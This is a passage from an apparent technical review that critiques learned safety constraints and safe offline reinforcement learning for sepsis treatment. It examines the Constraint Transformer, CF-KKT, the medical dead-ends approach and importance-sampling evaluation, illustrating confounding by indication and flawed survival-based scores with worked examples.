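SafeQIL is an online method that acts in its environment at every step of training, so it can't learn from hospital records as it stands. It was tested on four simulated robot tasks, with 40 human demonstrations for each. Compared with an unconstrained policy, it reduced the safety cost by 30% to 92% but usually earned much less reward. In a navigation task, the cost fell from 49 to 34 and the reward from 27 to 5, while the human demonstrators earned a reward of 11 with no safety cost. Even with practice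 in the environment, learning to stay near the demonstrations didn't make SafeQIL nearly as safe as the humans.

The approach at least equates unfamiliar with unsafe explicitly, whereas the Constraint Transformer may do so unintentionally. Applied to patients, it would also be limited because it scores states, not treatments. It would penalize an extreme vasopressor dose only after the patient's measurements had become unusual, but would immediately penalize a patient who arrived with a rare combination of problems.

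### Keeping only the examples that should be violations

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* presents CF-KKT, the closest of the three methods to the Constraint Transformer. Both learn a model from expert data and generate violating examples, but CF-KKT selects those examples much more strictly.

The program takes 24 consecutive expert steps and creates variants by randomly changing the actions. It runs each variant and the expert's original actions through the same learned model from the same starting point. It then compares the total rewards, including an estimate of rewards after the last step, and keeps only the variants that do better than the expert.

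A short proof justifies the selection by applying the previous section's reasoning to whole stretches of behaviour. If the expert earns the most reward possible under the constraint, and the model and the estimate of later rewards are exact, then any variant that earns more reward than the expert must break the constraint somewhere. Fang and colleagues describe no such selection. They set a high target but keep the generated stays whether or not the predicted reward exceeds what clinicians achieved.

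The assumptions hold only roughly, so the paper checks the selected variants against the true constraints, which are known in simulation. Across five simulated robot tasks, between 92% and 100% of the variants contained at least one real violation. In one task, no variant violated the constraint at the first step, but 83% did at the last. Effects that build up slowly, such as fluid overload in patients, would also require long trajectories.

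The paper also reports results for simpler versions of the method. One only lowered the cost on expert data and raised it on the generated examples, which is close to what the Constraint Transformer does. The table shows the share of steps in a separate, mixed-quality dataset that each version accepted as safe.

| Simulated task | Actually safe | Accepted by the simple version | Accepted by full CF-KKT |
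|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 77% | 2% | 68% |
| Ant with joint limits | 63% | 15% | 53% |
| Hopper with a joint limit | 45% | 9% | 24% |
| Half-cheetah with a position limit | 51% | 1% | 36% |
| Walker with a speed limit | 26% | 4% | 20% |

The simple version rejected almost everything that didn't come from the expert, even though nearly all its generated examples contained real violations. The Constraint Transformer starts from weaker examples, so it could well have the same problem. These tests used a fixed cut-off between safe and unsafe, while a graded cost can work with a more generous limit, so the comparison isn't exact. But a better cut-off wouldn't always help, because in the ant task with joint limits, the simple version ranked safe and unsafe steps slightly worse than chance.

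CF-KKT improves on this by learning more from the expert data. If a small change to an expert's action would have increased the reward and the expert didn't make it, the constraint was probably at its limit there. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, standard equations for the best solution under a constraint, express this reasoning and help the program place the boundary between safe and unsafe. The generated examples show which side is safe. Without the expert data, the cost rejected every step in all five tasks. In two of them, the resulting policies had no violations, but only because they did almost nothing, which in sepsis would be equivalent to withholding treatment.

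In the same tasks, policies trained with CF-KKT broke the constraint between 35% and 97% less often than those trained with ICSDICE. In the ant task with a speed limit, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps, while the reward fell by about a tenth. The researchers used no unsafe data to learn the constraint, but they then trained the robots' policies on the mixed-quality dataset, after removing the steps that violated the learned constraint.

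CF-KKT's selection would be a sensible addition to the Constraint Transformer, but it depends even more heavily on the clinicians being right. Its proof requires experts who can't be improved on without breaking a safety rule. In sepsis, a main reason to learn policies from clinicians' records is the hope of improving on their decisions. If clinicians tend to start vasopressors too late, a generated stay with an earlier start may earn more reward because the treatment is better. The method would label that stay a violation, and the learned cost would steer the policy away from the better treatment.

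## Did the learned cost remove dangerous doses?

Fang and colleagues used CDT and the learned cost to train a sepsis policy whose highest recommended vasopressor dose was 0.11. Physicians exceeded 0.75 in 2.27% of cases, and the DDPG policy did so in 7.44%. The new policy avoided these extreme doses, but it is less clear that the learned cost was the reason, or that the doses it did recommend would be enough to treat shock.

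The experiment combined four training methods (BCQ-Lagrangian, COptiDICE, VOCE and CDT) with four choices of cost: none, the hand-written thresholds, GPT-4's rule and the learned cost. Without a cost, each method trains for reward alone. The figures come from Fang and colleagues' preprint, revised on 14 October 2024, and may differ from those in the 2025 version in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*.

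The share of doses above 0.75 can't distinguish a careful policy from one that withholds treatment. CDT with the hand-written thresholds also had a share of 0%, but it almost stopped giving vasopressors. The dose comparison leaves out GPT-4's rule, so it doesn't show whether that rule would also have removed the high doses.

Comparing CDT with DDPG also doesn't isolate the effect of the learned cost, because the two policies were trained by different methods. CDT learns to reproduce recorded treatment, and physicians rarely gave doses above 0.75. Even without a cost, CDT would probably recommend such doses much less often than DDPG does. The learned cost may therefore account for only part of the fall from 7.44% to zero.

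### Is a maximum of 0.11 safe?

A policy that never goes above 0.11 barely reaches the typical range of 0.1 to 0.2. Where a physician gave 0.5, the policy would give at most 22% of that dose, and where a physician gave more than 0.75, less than 15%.

Some of those high doses may have been mistakes. Others probably went to patients whose blood pressure stayed too low on smaller doses, and for them a dose of 0.11 could be dangerously low. If 0.11 doesn't raise their blood pressure enough, the only other treatment the policy can give is fluids.

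The cost was learned to avoid giving every patient the same ceiling, but the policy trained with it behaves as if everyone had a ceiling of 0.11, about a ninth of the hand-written one. Its doses may still vary sensibly between patients below that level, but we can't tell from the maximum dose whether they do.

Switching a patient to such a policy could cause an abrupt change in dose. If the patient were receiving 0.9, the policy would cut the dose by at least 0.79 in a single step. A count of changes between the policy's own successive doses would not include this cut, because none of those changes can exceed 0.11.

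A low dose doesn't guarantee a safe patient either. Yan et al. (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, argue that limiting actions alone doesn't control the states that patients reach later. A better test would count doses that are too low as well as those that are too high. It could record how often the policy recommends much less than physicians gave to patients with low blood pressure. Researchers could also lower only the blood pressure in a patient's record and see whether the recommended dose rises.

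### A figure that contradicts the maximum

Another of Fang and colleagues' results makes the maximum uncertain. They measure how far the policy's vasopressor doses are from the physicians' using root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference. The policy's error is 1.13, compared with 0.32 for a policy that never gives any drug.

These numbers are incompatible with a maximum recommended dose of 0.11 if all the doses are in the same units and for the same patients. If a policy always recommends between 0 and 0.11, its error can exceed the error of giving nothing by at most 0.11, which makes it at most 0.32 + 0.11 = 0.43. For the error to reach 1.13, the root mean square of the recommended doses would have to be at least 1.13 − 0.32 = 0.81. Some doses would then be above 0.75, but the reported share above 0.75 is zero.

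One possible explanation is that some of the doses were rescaled for training and not converted back. The two results could also come from different versions of the policy, or one of them could be wrong. If the 0.11 is on a different scale, the policy may not be underdosing, but the claim that it avoids doses above 0.75 would also need checking.

### A score based on who survived

Fang and colleagues judge the policy's treatments by ω (omega), the score they also used to test target rewards. It is the share of survivors among the half of patients whose recorded doses were closest to the policy's. If patients tend to survive when their doctors treat them as the policy would, the policy may be recommending good treatment. Equal numbers of the patients survived and died, so ω would be about 50% if closeness to the policy had no connection with survival. A score of 60% means that 60% of the closer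 half survived, compared with 40% of the other half.

As written, Fang and colleagues' definition of closeness subtracts the physician's dose from the policy's and sorts the results in ascending order, keeping any minus signs. A recommendation far below the physician's dose would then rank as the closest match. Their scores make sense only if they actually sorted by the size of the difference, as a small invented example shows.

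| Outcome | Vasopressor doses the patients received |
|---|---|
| Survived | 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.50 |
| Died | 0.08, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 |

Suppose a policy recommends no vasopressor for any of these eight patients. The size of each difference is then the dose the patient received. The closest four patients received 0, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10, and three of them survived, so ω is 75%. If the minus signs were left in, the "closest" four would be those who received 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. One of them survived, so ω would be 25%.

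In the real data, the policy trained with CDT and the hand-written thresholds recommended almost no vasopressor, and its vasopressor score was 59.85%. If the sorting had taken signs into account, the score would have been about 40%, unless patients who received more vasopressor were more likely to survive. The only plausible reading is therefore that the sorting used size and ignored sign.

### Why withholding the drug scores well

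The score also has a more serious flaw. A policy that gives almost no vasopressor is useless for treating shock, yet it scores 59.85%, nearly ten points above chance. Doctors give more vasopressor to sicker patients, who die more often. The patients whose treatment was closest to this policy needed little or no vasopressor, and more of them survived. The score therefore measures how sick those patients were and provides almost no evidence about whether withholding the drug was a good idea.

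The same problem affects the policy with the learned cost, if its maximum really is 0.11. In the example, a policy that gives everyone 0.11 has the same four closest patients as one that gives nothing, so it also scores 75%. Any other choice of doses between 0 and 0.11 gives the same result. In the real data the two rankings could differ somewhat, but only among patients with fairly similar recorded doses. For example, two patients who both received more than 0.11 can change places only if their doses were less than 0.11 apart.

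Low doses and a high ω are therefore not independent signs of a good policy, because lowering every recommendation can improve both. Very high doses can likewise reduce ω. A policy that gave all eight patients 0.9 would be closest to the four with the highest recorded doses, and its ω would be 25%. Part of DDPG's poor score could come from its frequent high doses, whether or not particular patients needed them.

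A policy would gain nothing on ω by agreeing perfectly with good doctors. If it recommended exactly what every patient received, all the differences would be zero and the choice of the closest half would be arbitrary, so ω would be about 50%, a worse score than that of a policy that never gives a vasopressor.

For vasopressors, the score of a policy that gives none is a fairer baseline than 50%. The policies in the earlier test of target rewards scored between 56.8% and 58.8%, all below the 59.85% of the policy that gave almost none. They may have treated patients better, but ω can't show it. Comparing only patients who were about equally ill when the decision was made would reduce the problem, provided the records include most of what the doctors knew about them.

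### How much did the learned cost add?

In the main result, ω rose from 51.15% with DDPG to 60.00% with CDT and the learned cost, but most of that 8.85-point gain doesn't come from the cost.

| Comparison | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From DDPG to CDT with no cost | 51.15 | 58.90 | +7.75 |
| From no cost to the learned cost, both with CDT | 58.90 | 60.00 | +1.10 |
| From no cost to the learned cost, both with VOCE | 51.00 | 56.15 | +5.15 |
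| From GPT-4's rule to the learned cost, both with BCQ-Lagrangian | 57.88 | 54.49 | −3.39 |

About 88% of the headline gain comes from changing the training method, and the other 12% comes from adding the learned cost. Among 1,000 survivors and 1,000 patients who died, 1.10 points would mean 11 more survivors in the closer half.

A difference of 1.10 points could easily be due to chance. The scores vary by about 1.5 points between training runs that start from different random numbers. Fang and colleagues mention ten runs in the main text and five in an appendix. If the 1.5 is a standard deviation over ten runs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.67 points, and two equally good policies would differ by 1.10 points or more in roughly one comparison in eight. With five runs, they would differ by that much in more than one in four. Neither calculation accounts for the choice of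 patients, which also affects the score.

The strongest evidence for the learned cost comes from VOCE, whose ω score rose by 5.15 points. If VOCE's runs vary about as much as CDT's, that gain is too large to be explained by differences between runs. But VOCE without a cost scored only one point above chance, so it had much more room to improve, and even with the learned cost it scored below CDT without one. The gain also has the same weakness as every other ω score, since the cost may have raised it simply by lowering doses.

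With BCQ-Lagrangian, however, GPT-4's three-line rule beat the learned cost by 3.39 points, so the learned cost is not better with every training method. This doesn't prove that the rule describes danger better, because both costs were used with a limit of 10, which may be much stricter for one than for the other.

The test of target rewards is hard to reconcile with the main result. All of its scores, for fluids, vasopressors and the combination, are below the 58.90% that CDT scored with no cost. Fang and colleagues don't say which method they used to train the policies in this test. If it was CDT, the learned cost made the policy's score worse there. Results from another method would be of little use in choosing the best target for the policy they recommend.

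Four methods, four costs and three versions of ω give 48 scores to compare, not counting DDPG, and some will look impressive by luck. Choosing the method, cost and version of ω in advance, then running that one comparison on new patients, would be more convincing.

### Does the attention layer help?

Fang and colleagues also ran an ablation. They removed the attention layer, which weights the time windows of a stay, from the cost network and measured ω again to see what the layer contributed.

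This kind of test can reveal little with CDT, because the whole learned cost adds only 1.10 points. No single layer can account for much more than that unless the network without it does worse than no cost at all. Measuring one layer's share of such a small gain would take many more training runs. It would be better to test the layer with VOCE, where the learned cost made a larger difference.

The final policy's ω is also a very indirect measure of what the layer does. To test directly whether the layer makes a dangerous decision stand out, researchers could insert a single jump in dose from 0.1 to 0.9 into recorded stays and compare how much the total cost rises with and without the layer. They could repeat this with the jump early and late in the stay, since the layer's weights depend on what comes later in the stay.

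### Mechanical ventilation

A ventilator moves air into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe well enough alone, and doctors choose settings such as the oxygen concentration and the pressure. Fang and colleagues also apply their method to this problem, and plot how the policy's settings differ from the clinicians'. They conclude that in several medical situations their method leads to strategies associated with lower mortality.

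Measuring how far a policy's settings differ from clinicians' settings has a similar weakness to ω. Clinicians raise the oxygen and pressure as the lungs get worse. A policy that recommends low settings for everybody will therefore be closest to the settings given to patients with the healthiest lungs, who die less often. Mortality being lowest where the policy and the clinicians agree therefore doesn't show that the policy's settings are good.

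Plotting the differences has an advantage over a single score because it separates patients who received more support than the policy recommended from those who received less. Severity alone would produce higher mortality among those who received more. Higher mortality among those who received less would be more informative, because doctors usually give less support to patients who are doing well. It still wouldn't be proof, since a high recommendation may itself be a sign that the patient was very ill. A sepsis policy that never recommends a vasopressor dose above 0.11 can provide little of this evidence, because no patient can have received much less than it recommends.

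## Does a high cost mean a dangerous treatment or a sick patient?

Fang and colleagues also tested the cost function separately from any policy trained with it. They calculated the cost of each stay in the validation records and found that mortality rose with the cost. They argue that higher mortality often results from poor medical decisions, and conclude that the cost reflects the quality of those decisions.

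They then plotted the cost against individual measurements. It rose with the SOFA score and lactate, and it was higher when mean arterial pressure or heart rate was outside the normal range (70 to 100 mmHg and 60 to 100 beats per minute). It was also higher when patients had a high NEWS2 score, which hospitals use to detect deteriorating patients. The researchers call mean arterial pressure and the NEWS2 score hidden variables.

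These plots show that sicker patients have higher costs, but not that their treatment harmed them. The cost network's 48 input indicators include the SOFA score, lactate, heart rate and mean blood pressure, so it could give sick patients a high cost without using the dose. The "hidden" variables also repeat information in the state. Mean arterial pressure is another name for mean blood pressure, and hospitals calculate NEWS2 from breathing rate, oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness, all of which the state covers.

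When Fang and colleagues removed the attention layer, the cost no longer rose steadily with mortality. They conclude that the layer is crucial for assessing constraints. But the layer's weights depend on the whole stay, so the total cost can draw on a patient's last recorded hours. It could then track mortality closely even if it contained no information about which decisions contributed to the death.

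### How a helpful treatment can look deadly

Doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, so a treatment can be associated with death even if it helps. This is called confounding by indication. Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 patients, 100 of them severely ill and 900 mildly ill.

| Patients | Dose | Number | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | High | 80 | 48 | 60% |
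| Severely ill | Low | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Mildly ill | High | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Mildly ill | Low | 880 | 88 | 10% |

Among both the severely ill patients and the rest, those on high doses died less often than those on low doses. Yet overall, 49 of the 100 patients on high doses died (49%), compared with 102 of the 900 on low doses (11%). High doses look deadlier in the overall comparison because 80% of the patients who received them were severely ill, compared with about 2% of those on low doses. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

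A fairer comparison applies each dose's death rates to the same mix of patients. If all 1,000 patients had received high doses, about 105 would have died (60% of 100 plus 5% of 900). With low doses, about 160 would have died.

The overall figures don't prove that high doses help either. Suppose the 49 patients who died on high doses were 46 severely ill and 3 mildly ill, and the 102 who died on low doses were 10 severely ill and 92 mildly ill. The totals would be the same, but mortality would be higher on high doses in both groups, at 57.5% against 50% for the severely ill and 15% against about 10% for the mildly ill. Only the breakdown by severity distinguishes the two cases, and even that can mislead if doctors gave high doses to the sickest patients within each group.

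Suppose a cost function ignores the dose and gives every severely ill patient a cost of 0.8 and every mildly ill patient a cost of 0.2. In the table, 62% of patients with a cost of 0.8 died, compared with about 10% of those with a cost of 0.2. Mortality rises steeply with this cost, as in Fang and colleagues' plot, even though the cost doesn't indicate which dose is safer.

A better test would keep a patient's history fixed and change only the latest dose. In the table, a cost that measured harm would be higher for the low dose in both groups. Fang and colleagues report no comparison of different doses in equally ill patients.

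A cost that tracks severity could still be useful, because a policy can lower it by making patients healthier. But if most low-cost stays belong to mildly ill patients, the cost could also lead CDT to copy their treatment, as may have happened with the hand-written cost. Such copying might help explain why the policy's highest dose was only 0.11, although CDT also receives the patient's state, which should weaken the effect.

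### The studies of high vasopressor doses

The same problem affects the clinical evidence behind the dose thresholds. Fang and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Martin and colleagues for a mortality rate of 90% at vasopressor doses above 1, and a 2017 study by Auchet and colleagues for increased mortality at doses above 0.75.

Doctors adjust vasopressors to reach a target blood pressure, so patients tend to receive more than 1 when smaller doses have failed. Their dose partly reflects how badly their circulation is failing, and we would expect high mortality among them even if the drug did no harm.

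We also can't tell from the observed 90% mortality how many of these patients would have died at a lower dose. If all of them would have died with the dose capped at 0.5, the higher doses saved 10 in every 100. If only 70% would have died, the higher doses killed 20 in every 100.

Fang and colleagues list arrhythmias and organ damage among the possible results of unsafe vasopressor dosing, but low blood pressure is dangerous too, and the right balance probably varies between patients. A randomised trial of different dose ceilings would give much better evidence, because chance would decide which patients could receive the higher doses. Without such evidence, a recommended dose above 0.75 is a reason to check the recommendation, but not proof that it is unsafe.

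### Were the clinicians' decisions optimal?

Fang and colleagues trained on 14,313 expert stays and do not mention excluding patients who died. Their data include deaths, since their score ω compares equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died. The cost network therefore probably learned to give a low cost to the treatment of many patients who died.

That isn't necessarily a mistake, because patients can die despite the best possible treatment. But it conflicts with how Fang and colleagues interpret the mortality plot. They train the cost on the assumption that the recorded decisions were optimal, then validate it by attributing higher mortality to poor decisions in records from the same source. If the decisions were optimal, the plot must reflect something else, most likely how sick the patients were. But if poor decisions caused many of the deaths, the network was trained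 to give such decisions a low cost.

Training only on survivors wouldn't necessarily solve this. In the table, the share who received high doses falls from 10% of all patients to 6% of the 849 survivors, so high doses would look more unusual even though they helped. But among the severely ill, the share rises from 80% to 84%, so high doses would look less unusual, as they should. Removing the deaths therefore helps only if the network compares patients who are equally ill.

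Yan et al. make a weaker assumption about clinicians. They argue that individual treatment decisions are generally safe but the overall strategy may not be the best, because doctors can't fully take in a patient's history and may rely on rules of thumb or short-term goals. This would be a good reason to keep a policy close to recorded treatments, but not to infer that the treatments clinicians avoided are dangerous, because clinicians may have overlooked a better option.

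### Dangerous, or just less effective?

Even perfect clinicians would leave records that are open to more than one explanation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse of Fang and colleagues' problem, in which the constraints are known and the reward is not. One of their results applies to both. Under certain assumptions, maximising a reward r within cost limits gives the same behaviour as maximising the reward

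r − Ψξ*

with no limits at all. Here Ψ contains the costs of each combination of state and action, and ξ* contains a penalty weight for each type of cost, like λ in the Lagrangian method.

In the earlier three-dose example, doctors who limit the average cost to 0.2 always give the medium dose. With a penalty weight of 0.8, the low, medium and high doses are worth 1.00, 1.44 and 1.20. Doctors with no safety limit might value the doses at these same amounts, perhaps because the high dose doesn't work very well. They would also always give the medium dose, so the two groups' records would be identical.

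The difference appears only when circumstances change. Suppose the high dose brings 0.5 more benefit in a new group of patients. The doctors without a limit now value it at 1.70 and switch to it, while the doctors with a limit still give the medium dose. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that a reward with the penalty built in isn't guaranteed to work under different dynamics or safety constraints, which fits what Yue and colleagues found in their grid experiments. Records from hospitals with different kinds of patients might therefore help separate danger from lack of benefit, if all their doctors observe the same safety limits.

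Fang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by assuming the reward is known. But the SOFA formula is only a rough summary of what doctors try to achieve. If doctors also want to spare patients discomfort or get them off a ventilator sooner, the method may treat decisions made for those reasons as evidence of danger.

Benac, Sharma and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same kind of evidence in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*. They assume that experts act nearly optimally, and they use gaps in the experts' records to improve estimates of how patients respond to treatment. Doctors may rarely give a treatment because patients do worse on it than a model fitted to sparse data would predict. They report better decisions in artificial tasks and for intensive care patients with low blood pressure. Because their method can explain a missing treatment without a hidden safety rule,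 the absence of a treatment is weak evidence on its own that such a rule exists.

### Other reasons for avoiding a treatment

Experts may also avoid something safe out of habit or preference. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, encounter this problem in simulated control tasks, including steering a car and flying a quadcopter. Their method starts with a controller that pursues the goal without regard to safety, then learns a constraint from the places where experts depart from what that controller would do. They warn that if experts do so for reasons other than safety, the learned constraint will be stricter than necessary and treat some safe states as unsafe.

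In a hospital, the other reason could be a local protocol. If doctors always give several litres of fluid before starting a vasopressor, the records will contain hardly any early vasopressors. A learned cost function could then mark an early start as dangerous, although the records contain no evidence about its effects.

Doctors also differ in what they are trying to achieve. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, object to the common assumptions that all experts have the same goals and that the reward is known. Their method, MOCI, divides experts into a set number of types, each with its own reward, while assuming that all of them obey the same hard constraints. It repeats three steps:

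1. Estimate the probability that each trajectory came from each type of expert.
2. Adjust each type's reward to fit the trajectories that probably belong to it.
3. Forbid a state that no expert visited if doing so makes the recorded behaviour sufficiently more likely.

For example, suppose two types of doctor are equally common, and one starts vasopressors early in 70% of patients and the other in 20%. If the record shows an early start, there is a 78% chance (0.7/0.9) that the doctor is of the first type. If the method allows for two types, it doesn't have to treat their disagreement as a response to danger.

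Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on a six-by-six grid. They generated ten trajectories from an expert who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks, then mixed them without labels. Neither expert could enter water. MOCI marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some harmless squares that neither expert had visited.

Hospital records would be harder to divide this way. The clearest difference between two stays is often how sick the patients were, so a program that sorts stays by treatment might separate severe cases from mild ones and wrongly attribute the difference to doctors' goals. Like Scobee and Sastry's method, MOCI learns only absolute bans.

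### States with no way back

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* gives a theoretical reason to expect high costs for very sick patients, even when the method works perfectly. The learned constraint covers both failures and the states from which failure is certain, which together make up the backward reachable tube.

The main step of the proof is that the rules "don't fail" and "stay out of the tube" lead to exactly the same behaviour. An expert who never fails must stay out of the tube, because failure is unavoidable once inside it. Conversely, an expert who stays out of the tube never fails, because the tube includes all the failures. We therefore can't tell from safe demonstrations, however many we have, which rule the expert was following.

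If failure means death, a constraint of this kind would identify patients who can no longer be saved, but not the decision that put them in that position. That decision might have been made many hours earlier, or there might not be one, since some patients are beyond saving when they arrive.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to hospital records, because it assumes that the experts never fail. It also counts a state as safe only if some policy can avoid failure under the worst possible disturbances. Hardly any patient in septic shock would meet that standard, since a bad enough turn of events could kill almost any of them. A definition of safety for patients needs to use probabilities.

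### Medical dead-ends

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, provide such a version. They define a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die regardless of all future treatment. They then limit how often a policy may choose a treatment according to the probability that it leads there:

P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ p ⟹ π(s, a) ≤ 1 − p

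P_D(s, a) is the probability that treatment a takes a patient in state s to a dead-end, F_D(s, a) is the probability that the patient dies immediately, and π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses the treatment. For example, if a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death at least 80% of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

Nobody can observe directly whether a patient has reached a dead-end, so Fatemi and colleagues estimate it with a simple reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The total for a stay is then −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, which makes the expected return equal to minus the probability of death. Let Q_D(s, a) be the return to expect after treatment a if every later treatment is the best available. Then −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest probability of death that is still achievable. It can't be less than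 P_D + F_D, because death is certain from a dead-end. A policy therefore satisfies the rule for every value of p if

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

A second network uses a reward of +1 for recovery to confirm suspected dead-ends. Another network summarises the patient's measurements over time as a single state.

This approach can distinguish a sick patient from a harmful treatment. In the table, suppose severity is known and each patient receives only one dose. The high dose gives the lowest risk of death in both groups, 60% for severely ill patients and 5% for mildly ill ones. The low dose raises that risk by 10 percentage points for the severely ill and 5 for the mildly ill. Subtracting the risk under the best treatment leaves only the risk that a different choice could have avoided. By this measure, the low dose is more harmful in both groups.

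The rule uses the whole risk, without the subtraction. For severely ill patients in the example, it allows the high dose at most 40% of the time and the low dose at most 30%. These add up to 70%, so a policy that must choose one of the two cannot follow the rule. In a true dead-end, every treatment has a limit of zero. The rule is therefore better suited to warning about particular treatments than to producing a complete policy, and Fatemi and colleagues mainly propose it for identifying treatments to avoid.

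They first tested the method on a grid game with exits that represent life and death. From certain squares, every route leads to a death exit, though it may take many moves. Even before training was complete, the estimated returns for death and for recovery correctly identified most of these squares.

They then applied it to intensive care patients with sepsis. They estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced the chance of survival, in some cases as early as 24 hours before death. The networks also detected serious deterioration 4 to 8 hours before clinicians intervened.

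This method learns from what happened to patients, so unlike the Constraint Transformer, it doesn't assume that clinicians chose the best treatment. But it still needs a state that captures how sick the patients were. If severity were missing from the example, the program would compare 49% with 11% and warn against the high dose. The 12% figure also depends on the state capturing severity, and on estimates for treatments that may be rare in the records. Fatemi and colleagues note that networks of this kind tend to overestimate values, which here means underestimating the risk of death, so the program raises fewer false alarms but misses more of the dangerous treatments.

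### Separate limits for rare and dangerous treatment

A single learned cost can be high because a treatment is rare or because it is dangerous, and the number alone doesn't reveal which. Yan et al. use separate limits in their method, Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning. The policy has to solve

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗgₜ] ≤ κ_g and E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] ≤ κ_c

where gₜ is 1 if the combination of state and treatment is too unlike those in the records, and 0 otherwise. The cost cₜ measures physiological danger. In their sepsis experiment, Yan et al. require an oxygen saturation of at least 92% and a urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour, with a separate limit for each.

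The test for unfamiliar combinations, which they call a guardian, estimates how densely the records cover the area around a combination and rejects it if the density is below a threshold. Suppose a common treatment will probably let a patient's oxygen saturation fall to 88%. It fails the physiological limit but passes the guardian, because the records contain many similar cases. An unusually large dose with a good predicted outcome passes the physiological limit but fails the guardian, because the prediction is based on too few similar cases. A doctor can see which limit a recommendation is close to and respond accordingly.

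The method trains its policy in a simulator built from the records. Given a patient's state and a treatment, the simulator finds similar recorded cases and uses them to predict the next state. Researchers can therefore simulate the same patients under two policies and compare the costs. How sick the patients were on arrival can't explain any difference, which is an advantage over comparing recorded stays. But the comparison is only as reliable as the simulator's predictions.

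Yan et al. used 18,923 stays from MIMIC-III. Estimated mortality was 6.32% under the clinicians' treatment and 1.38% under the policy with both kinds of limit, a fall of 78%. Time in unsafe states also fell, by about 50% for low oxygen and 20% for low urine output.

Most of the improvement seems to come from staying close to the records. A policy with the guardian but no physiological limits cut estimated mortality by 63%, to 2.32%, and reduced low urine output almost as much as the policy with limits did (19.0% against 19.6%). The two policies used slightly different training algorithms, so the comparison isn't exact. Without the guardian, policies trained in the simulator almost never agreed with clinicians, and their simulated patients behaved too erratically for a mortality estimate.

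Yan et al. also prove that, with enough data, a policy that meets the guardian's limit will probably stay within familiar territory for a chosen number of steps. Their formula for how much data is enough looks wrong. With a margin of 0.01 between its two tolerance levels, 13 recorded combinations would give 95% confidence in the guardian's boundary, which is implausible for 13 patient features and two doses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such bounds, squares the margin instead of the number of records and would require about 15,000. The dataset is large enough for that too, so the mistake may not matter much in practice. The experiments use a simpler guardian than the one in the proof.

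A more serious problem is that the state leaves out blood pressure and lactate, although low blood pressure is the main reason for giving a vasopressor. Yan et al. kept ten time-varying measurements that correlated with the SOFA score, mostly related to breathing, urine and fluids, and added age, gender and readmission.

Suppose two patients have the same 13 values, but one has a mean blood pressure of 50 and the other 80. Doctors will usually give more vasopressor to the patient at 50, who is also more likely to die. The simulator treats them as the same kind of patient, so it can attribute the difference in outcome to the drug. A policy that withheld vasopressors from patients who needed them could then appear to save lives. The 78% fall comes from this kind of simulator. Repeating the experiment with blood pressure and lactate in the state would show how much of the fall remains.

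## Can hospital records show that such a policy would save lives?

Fang and colleagues tested their policy only on the records of patients whom clinicians had treated without it, an approach called off-policy evaluation. The score ω, which uses only doses and survival, is a crude form of this. More formal methods estimate what the patients' total reward would have been under the new policy. These methods need no new patients, but in intensive care their estimates can depend on the records of only a few patients.

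### How a few patients come to dominate

Importance sampling, the basis of Xu and colleagues' main measure, gives each recorded stay a weight. For patient i, it is

wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the new policy would give the treatment recorded in window t, and π_b(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that clinicians would. If Gᵢ is the patient's total reward, ordinary importance sampling takes the average of wᵢGᵢ over all patients. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead:

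V = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) reports that the ordinary version is right on average but varies widely, especially when stays are long and the two policies differ a lot. The weighted version varies less but has a bias that disappears as the number of patients grows.

Suppose clinicians choose between treatments A and B with equal probability in every window, while a new policy would choose A 80% of the time. Each window with A multiplies a patient's weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each window with B multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. In 1,024 stays of ten windows each, we would expect the following:

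| Windows with treatment A | Patients | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 110 | 11% |
| 9 | 10 | 27.5 | 27% |
| 8 | 45 | 6.9 | 30% |
| 7 | 120 | 1.7 | 20% |
| 6 or fewer | 848 | 0.43 or less | 12% |

The one patient who received A throughout counts for 11% of the estimate. If that patient had died instead of surviving, the estimated survival rate under the new policy would be 11 percentage points lower.

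The effective sample size measures how many patients the estimate really depends on:

(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

In the example it is about 47. With a survival rate of around 80%, 47 patients give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect a policy that saved three more patients in every hundred.

The problem is worse for a policy that always recommends one treatment. If the new policy always gave A, any stay that included B would have a weight of zero, and the estimate would be a single patient's outcome. Sun and Tang avoid zero weights by evaluating a softened policy, which follows the recommendation 90% of the time and otherwise chooses as clinicians would. In the example, the softened policy would give A in 95% of windows, so about 40% of ten-window stays would include at least one B. The score is therefore for a somewhat different policy from the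 one a hospital would use.

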